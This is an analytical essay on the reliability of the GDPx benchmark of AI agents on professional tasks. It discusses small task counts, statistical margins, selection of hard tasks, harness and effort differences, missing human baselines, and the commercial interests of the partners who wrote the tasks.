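Better tools and more reasoning help, but the measured effects are much smaller than the gap between GDPx and APEX-Agents. On Artificial Analysis' version of the Harvey benchmark, Astra for Law 6.2 scored 20.8% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 15.0%, both at maximum reasoning. Astra for Law's integrated legal search index may account for part of the difference, and so could chance, since the benchmark version has only 120 tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra's score rose from 8.1% at medium reasoning to 15.0% at maximum, while its cost per task rose from $2.49 to $6.35.

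Faults in a test can have a larger effect. Vals AI found that the software for reading agents' submissions dropped tracked changes in Word documents, so the AI judges couldn't see which text an agent had inserted or deleted when editing a contract. Vals AI fixed the fault.

Harvey also removed 17 criteria that no agent could have met. If each belonged to a different task, 17 of the 120 tasks (14%) were impossible to complete before the correction.

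The GDPx launch results show no sign of such faults, but scores from other benchmarks can't rule them out. Those scores also can't show how much of the difficulty comes from task length and how much from SemiAnalysis seeking out tasks that leading models usually fail. That would require testing the same models on the GDPx tasks with different tools, or publishing partial scores and human completion times for each task.

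### The companies behind the tests

Most of these publishers have a commercial interest in professional work by AI. Mercor and Surge AI sell data that human experts create and AI labs use to train models. A difficult test can help them sell it by showing where models are weak. High scores can also help if they suggest that training on expert data works.

Vals AI and Artificial Analysis, which specialize in evaluating models, both work with Harvey, a seller of AI agents for legal work that supplies the tasks for their legal rankings. Harvey is also an OpenAI customer and can build on Astra for Law, the product at the top of Artificial Analysis' ranking. That relationship doesn't make the result wrong. Artificial Analysis runs the test itself, with judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It says it found minimal bias by the judges towards their own work, and it averages the three judges' scores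 to limit any remaining bias.

Harvey's public tasks make it easier for outsiders to check such results. Mercor's *Harvey LAB* reports a best score of 27.4% on 1,749 of them, close to the 27.1% that Vals AI found on the private set. If labs had trained their models heavily on the public tasks, the public score would probably be much higher.

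## How far the domain scores can be trusted

Within days of GDPx's launch, Le Fil IA cited unnamed "observers" who said that each domain has only a few tasks, which weakens the scores statistically, and that test conditions differ from one model to another. The criticisms appeared in its summary of a November 5 report by The Decoder. Other reasons for caution include how SemiAnalysis and its partners chose the tasks and the partners' own commercial interests.

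### Small numbers of tasks

The 206 tasks average about 19 per domain, but the number probably varies between domains. If each of the 14 data partners wrote an equal share, chip design would have 44 tasks, materials science 29 and every other domain 15.

In a domain with 19 tasks and binary grading, solving one more task every time raises a model's domain score by 5.3 points and its overall score by 0.5 points. At launch, Opus 5.5 led Gemini 4 Carbon by 1.1 points, equivalent to two or three tasks.

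So few tasks also can't show that a model's true success rate is zero. The 19 tasks are a sample of all the similar tasks that the partner could have written. If a model would succeed on a share *p* of that larger set, the chance that it fails all 19 is:

P(no successes) = (1 − p)¹⁹

This comes to 5% when *p* is 14.6%, so a model that can do about one such task in seven would still score zero one time in 20. The table gives the corresponding limit for other numbers of tasks.

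| Tasks in the domain | Domain points per extra task solved | Overall points per extra task solved | Highest success rate compatible with a zero (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0 | 0.9 | 25.9% |
| 15 | 6.7 | 0.6 | 18.1% |
| 19 | 5.3 | 0.5 | 14.6% |
| 30 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 9.5% |

Nearly all of the 20 models scored zero in finance and legal, which is strong evidence that those particular tasks are hard. But because the models all attempted the same tasks, their scores add little evidence about how agents would do on other finance and legal tasks.

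Running each task three times averages out luck within a task, such as whether the agent happens to open the right file first, but it doesn't show how the model would do on a different task. Suppose a model always solves three of the 19 tasks and never solves the other 16. Its second and third attempts at each task would have the same result as the first, so the 57 attempts would provide no more information than 19.

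Most models will fall somewhere between that case and full independence. If *r* is the correlation between attempts at the same task, and *n* the number of tasks, then:

effective number of results = 3n / (1 + 2r)

Three attempts at each of 19 tasks are equivalent to 57 independent results if the attempts at a task are unrelated. A model that scores zero could then plausibly have a true success rate of up to about 5%. If the correlation between attempts is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 29 independent results, and the limit rises to about 10%. If attempts at the same task always end the same way, they are equivalent to 19, and the limit is 14.6%.

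Comparisons between models are more reliable than the scores themselves, because every model gets the same tasks. Only tasks that one model solves and the other fails are evidence of which is better. Suppose each pair of models below differs on 30 tasks, and all tasks have equal weight and a single pass-or-fail result.

| Comparison | Lead in points | Lead in tasks | Split of the 30 tasks | Chance of a split at least this uneven between equal models |
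|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 2 or 3 | 16 to 14 | 86% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 | 2.9 | About 6 | 18 to 12 | 36% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Opus 5.5 | 7.3 | About 15 | 22 to 8 | 1.6% |

Opus 5.5's first place at launch could easily have been luck. GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Opus 5.5 is much harder to explain by luck, although the chance of luck producing such a lead rises to about 9% if the two models differed on 60 tasks instead of 30.

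Luck matters even more when SemiAnalysis names the best model in a domain. If five equally good models each had a 20% chance of success on every attempt in a domain of 19 tasks, the best would score about 26 on average and the worst about 14, by chance. Gemini 4 Carbon's narrow win in software engineering is therefore weak evidence that it was the best model for that work. GPT-6 Astra's "convincing" win in recursive self-improvement is better evidence, but how much better depends on the size of the gap.

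Margins of error would make the domain scores easier to judge. Mercor reports them for APEX-Agents, where Sonnet 5.5 scored 75.5% plus or minus 4.7 points and Opus 5.5 scored 73.5% plus or minus 4.9. The difference between the two scores is smaller than either margin. The model comparison on the GDPx website gives scores to one decimal place without margins. If repeated attempts at a task always had the same result, a score of 75.5% in a domain of 19 pass-or-fail tasks would have a margin of roughly 19 points.

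The best defense of the small task counts is that hard tasks are expensive, since specialists have to write each one and running it also costs money. TecStudio's *Gemini 4 Carbon perde por pouco para Claude em benchmark* (2026), a Brazilian news report on the launch, reports a cost of $51 per task for Opus 5.5. If that is the price of one attempt, a full run of 206 tasks with three attempts each costs about $31,500. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many tasks and cost about $126,000 for that one model. For the same running cost, SemiAnalysis would learn more from 618 tasks attempted once than from 206 attempted three times, but specialists would have to write another 412 tasks.

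### Tasks chosen because models fail them

SemiAnalysis aimed for a success rate below 20%, so the tasks' difficulty is partly a choice, which can reverse the order of two domains. Suppose models solve 60% of one partner's draft legal tasks and 40% of another partner's draft chip-design tasks, and each partner keeps only its hardest drafts. If models solve none of the remaining legal tasks but 15% of the remaining chip-design tasks, they look weaker at law than at chip design, even though they did better on the original legal tasks.

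The zero in law shows that Chakra's tasks were harder for the models than the tasks from Aria, Arcverex and Ergodex, but not that models are worse at law than at chip design. The finance result has the same limit. Opus 5.5 probably scored zero on Living Context's tasks, but it got 67.85% on the Vals AI test of financial research.

This objection applies less to rankings within a domain, since all the models face the same hard tasks. But those rankings would still be unfair if the partners had used particular models to decide which tasks to keep. For example, if a partner tested its draft tasks on Opus 5.5 and discarded the ones it solved, another model that is no better overall but makes different mistakes would score higher than Opus 5.5 on the remaining tasks.

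SemiAnalysis names GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 as examples of the models its tasks had to challenge, so the selection of tasks could have lowered their scores. The results suggest that the effect was small. Google released Carbon shortly before the launch, and only to selected users, so the partners probably did not have it while they were writing most of the tasks. Carbon still finished behind Opus 5.5, and Gemini 4 Neon, which came out later, scored below Carbon. If selection had severely handicapped the older models, these newer ones should have beaten Opus 5.5 easily.

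Le Fil IA was cautious about the exact GDPx figures but thought their order of magnitude was a useful corrective to promises that agents will soon take over whole occupations. SWE-CoWork, another hard benchmark, gives that view some support. Faisal reports that the two best agents finished fewer than 8% of their assignments in its simulated software company. But both benchmarks were designed to be difficult, and Opus 5.5, one of those two agents, passes about three-quarters of Mercor's multi-hour tasks.

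### Tools, effort and spending

Le Fil IA doesn't say what differed between the tests of different models, but several things could have. A model can't open files or run programs by itself. It needs a harness, a program that gives it the task, carries out its instructions and returns the results, and a poor harness can make a good model fail. *Evaluating agents on the Hub* (Rogge, 2026) explains that a harness may take a model through hundreds of these steps, and that grading can require another AI model as a judge. Most models also have an effort setting that controls how much they reason, and the tester may limit their time or spending.

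These conditions also vary in other benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Carbon scored 59 and Opus 5.5 scored 62 on an index of coding-agent tests. Carbon ran in Google's Antigravity tool at high effort, while Opus 5.5 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code at maximum effort. The three-point gap could come from the models, the tools or the settings.

At least one such difference was hard to avoid on GDPx. Unless Meta gave it special access, SemiAnalysis had to test Muse Wonder Full inside Muse Code, but it could run most of the other models through an API with a harness of its choice. Muse Code may have helped or hurt the model, so the model's win in cybersecurity could be partly due to the harness, as well as to skill and lighter filtering.

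Spending differed widely too. TecStudio gives a cost of $16 per task for Carbon, less than a third of the figure for Opus 5.5. The gap may reflect a higher price for the same amount of text rather than a larger budget for Opus 5.5. Google was also offering a 50% launch discount on Carbon, so if the $16 includes it, the normal cost would be about $32. The cost chart on the SemiAnalysis website can show output tokens instead of dollars, which helps separate a model's price from the amount of text it produces.

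Changing a model's reasoning effort setting can move its score by more than the gaps between the top models in the GDPx ranking. On the Harvey legal tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.9 points higher at maximum reasoning than at medium. A gain that large in one GDPx domain would add 0.6 points to the overall score. The same gain in all 11 domains would add 6.9 points, which is six times Opus 5.5's lead at launch.

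Testing models in different setups, each recommended by the model's developer, is reasonable if the question is what to buy, because customers buy a model together with its tools and can choose the effort setting that suits it. Using a single harness for every model could also be unfair, since developers often train models to work with their own tools. But each score then describes the whole package, so a buyer who plans to use the model in other software can't expect the same result. Running a few models in two harnesses, or at several effort levels, would show how much the setup affects GDPx scores.

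### Whether a professional could pass

In its discussion of the launch results, SemiAnalysis compares the models with one another but not with people. A human baseline, the score of professionals on the same tasks under the same rules, would help readers interpret the zeros. If experienced lawyers complete 80% of Chakra's tasks, agents are far behind them, but if lawyers complete only 10%, the rule is so strict that a zero is weak evidence of a gap between agents and lawyers.

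The baseline has to come from someone who gets only the files and instructions that the agent gets, not from the expert who wrote the task and already knows the answer. If the finance tasks are as long as those in DeepFinance, which take 27 hours on average, one attempt at each of 19 tasks would take about 513 hours, or three months of full-time work. A smaller check would still be useful, because a single success by an outside expert proves that a task is possible.

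Such checks matter more for GDPx than for an easier benchmark, because selecting hard tasks also selects broken ones. Suppose experts draft 100 tasks, and ten are impossible because of a mistake, such as a missing document or a wrong reference answer. Models usually fail 20 of the other 90. If the benchmark keeps only the tasks that models fail, it has 30 tasks, and selection alone has raised the share of broken ones from 10% to 33%.

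SemiAnalysis relies on its partners' expertise to prevent this, and says many popular benchmarks include "downright unfair" tasks. But specialists also make mistakes. Harvey had to remove 17 impossible criteria from its legal benchmark. A second specialist who works without the reference answer is more likely to find such a mistake than the person who made it.

Scores above zero are somewhat reassuring because they show that at least some of a domain's tasks are possible. Binary grading provides no such evidence for finance and legal, where a zero could mean that the tasks are sound but very hard, or that they contain an error nobody has noticed. Partial scores can help here. If every model loses credit on the same criterion while meeting most of the others, that criterion should be rechecked.

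Even a sound task differs from a job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects. They expect progress on these tests to go along with real usefulness, but warn that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score wouldn't mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

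The same difference between the test and the job affects low scores. An employee who finds a contradiction in the files can ask a colleague, and a manager can correct a draft before it goes out. An agent that has to work alone may fail a task it would complete if a human answered one question. How often this happens on GDPx depends on whether its tasks let the agent ask questions.

### What outsiders can inspect

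The GDPx website publishes the overall scores, the comparison by domain and the names of the partners. Its section for rollouts is potentially the most useful part, because a record of an attempt can show why the agent failed, which a score can't. A lawyer who reads a failed legal attempt can judge whether the agent missed a minor date or misunderstood the case. A record can also show whether the agent ran out of time, had a broken tool or refused the task.

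SemiAnalysis published both of its newsletter posts about GDPx as paid articles, so more people can see the scores than can read the full explanation behind them.

SemiAnalysis has been more open with AgentX, its hardware benchmark. Quilici and colleagues released it as fully open source and valued the accompanying dataset at $3 million. But AgentX measures how well chips run AI models, so publishing its workload doesn't give away any answers. If SemiAnalysis published every GDPx task with its solution, developers could train their models on them, deliberately or by accident, and later scores would mean little.

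Benchmark developers normally keep part of a benchmark secret for this reason. By December 2025, OpenAI had published 220 of the 1,320 tasks in *GDPval*, about one in six, and had not released the harness. Specialists can use a sample like that to check the quality of the tasks while the rest stay hidden. The same share of GDPx would be about three tasks per domain, too few to estimate an error rate but enough for a banker or a lawyer to see what kind of work the agents scored zero on.

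Outsiders can also run a test whose tasks are not all public. Rogge evaluated six open models on a physical engineering benchmark from Google, which he describes as private, and published his code. An arrangement like this would let an independent group rerun a few GDPx models and check whether it gets similar scores.

### Agreement with SemiAnalysis's own impressions

SemiAnalysis also cites its staff's impressions of the models, which matched both the shorter launch ranking and the chart of cost against performance. Comparing results with impressions can catch a large error. If GLM 5.3, which came last of the 13 models on the website, had beaten Opus 5.5, the staff would have had good reason to look for a fault in the software.

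The staff's impressions of the models are little help in checking the domain scores. They are not an independent test, because the staff knew how the models had done on other benchmarks and probably used some models more than others. The impressions are also general, and few people have used 20 models for chip design, contract review and materials science.

SemiAnalysis's impressions have also been wrong before. It predicted the demise of Google's Gemini models earlier in 2026, and Kan and colleagues admit, "Clearly we were wrong."

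In the same post, SemiAnalysis dismisses the opinions of Twitter users who preferred Gemini 4 Neon to GPT-6.2 Astra. The staff of a research firm may well give the models harder problems than those users do. But SemiAnalysis needs to show that its staff are better judges before it can count their impressions as evidence for GDPx and dismiss impressions that conflict with it.

Tests by other organizations are a stronger check, and they only partly agree with GDPx. Five days before the GDPx launch post, Artificial Analysis ranked Carbon first on its general index, with the best score on four of nine tests, whereas GDPx ranked it second. Artificial Analysis also found Carbon second to Opus 5.5 on FrontierCode 1.1, 51% to 56%. This makes Carbon's narrow GDPx win in software engineering more believable than the older Argon's results would suggest.

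The agreement does not hold for office work. AA-Briefcase rates models with Elo points, a chess rating system in which a larger lead means a higher chance of winning a direct comparison. Grok 4.7 had 1638 points and Carbon 1609, which implies that Grok would win about 54% of the time. But on GDPx, Carbon scored 10.9 and Grok 3.9. Both results can be right because the tests reward different things, but the GDPx ranking would be of little use to a company that wants help with presentations and reports.

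### The partners' commercial interests

SemiAnalysis credits recent improvements in specialized benchmarks largely to "RL environment startups", companies that build practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Several GDPx partners do this kind of work. Datacurve sells coding data to AI labs, and a co-founder of Chakra Labs has written about what makes a training task worth paying for. Arithmetic builds security environments for training models, and LatchBio has presented its work on environments for biology. SemiAnalysis's general remark is weaker evidence that Living Context, which wrote the finance tasks, does this work too.

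A company that sells training tasks in a field benefits when models look weak there. A result like "Basically every model scores exactly 0" could help sell legal training data. Chakra therefore had less reason than a neutral examiner to worry that its tasks were too hard, though this doesn't mean that it made them unfair.

The partners' sales of training tasks could also distort the ranking. If an AI lab buys tasks from the company that wrote a GDPx domain, they may share a format, a style of instruction and a way of checking answers with the test tasks, even if none of the test tasks are included. If training on them raises the lab's model from 20 to 40 in that domain, its overall score rises by 1.8 points, more than the gap between first and second place at launch. That gain would reflect both real skill and familiarity with one company's tasks.

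SemiAnalysis could answer that most people who know how to write hard, checkable tasks also sell them. These sellers have a reason to be careful, because a lab that trains a model on faulty tasks wastes money and may not buy from them again. Using 14 partners limits any one partner's influence on the overall score, but nine of the 11 domain scores each depend on a single company.

SemiAnalysis could address much of the problem by publishing which labs buy data from which partners, and whether the partners have agreed not to sell the test tasks or close copies of them. It is already recruiting staff for a second version of GDPx, which Le Fil IA suggested might have more tasks and more uniform test conditions. Adding a second partner in both finance and legal would be just as valuable, because a zero on two companies' tasks would be much harder to attribute to one company's habits.
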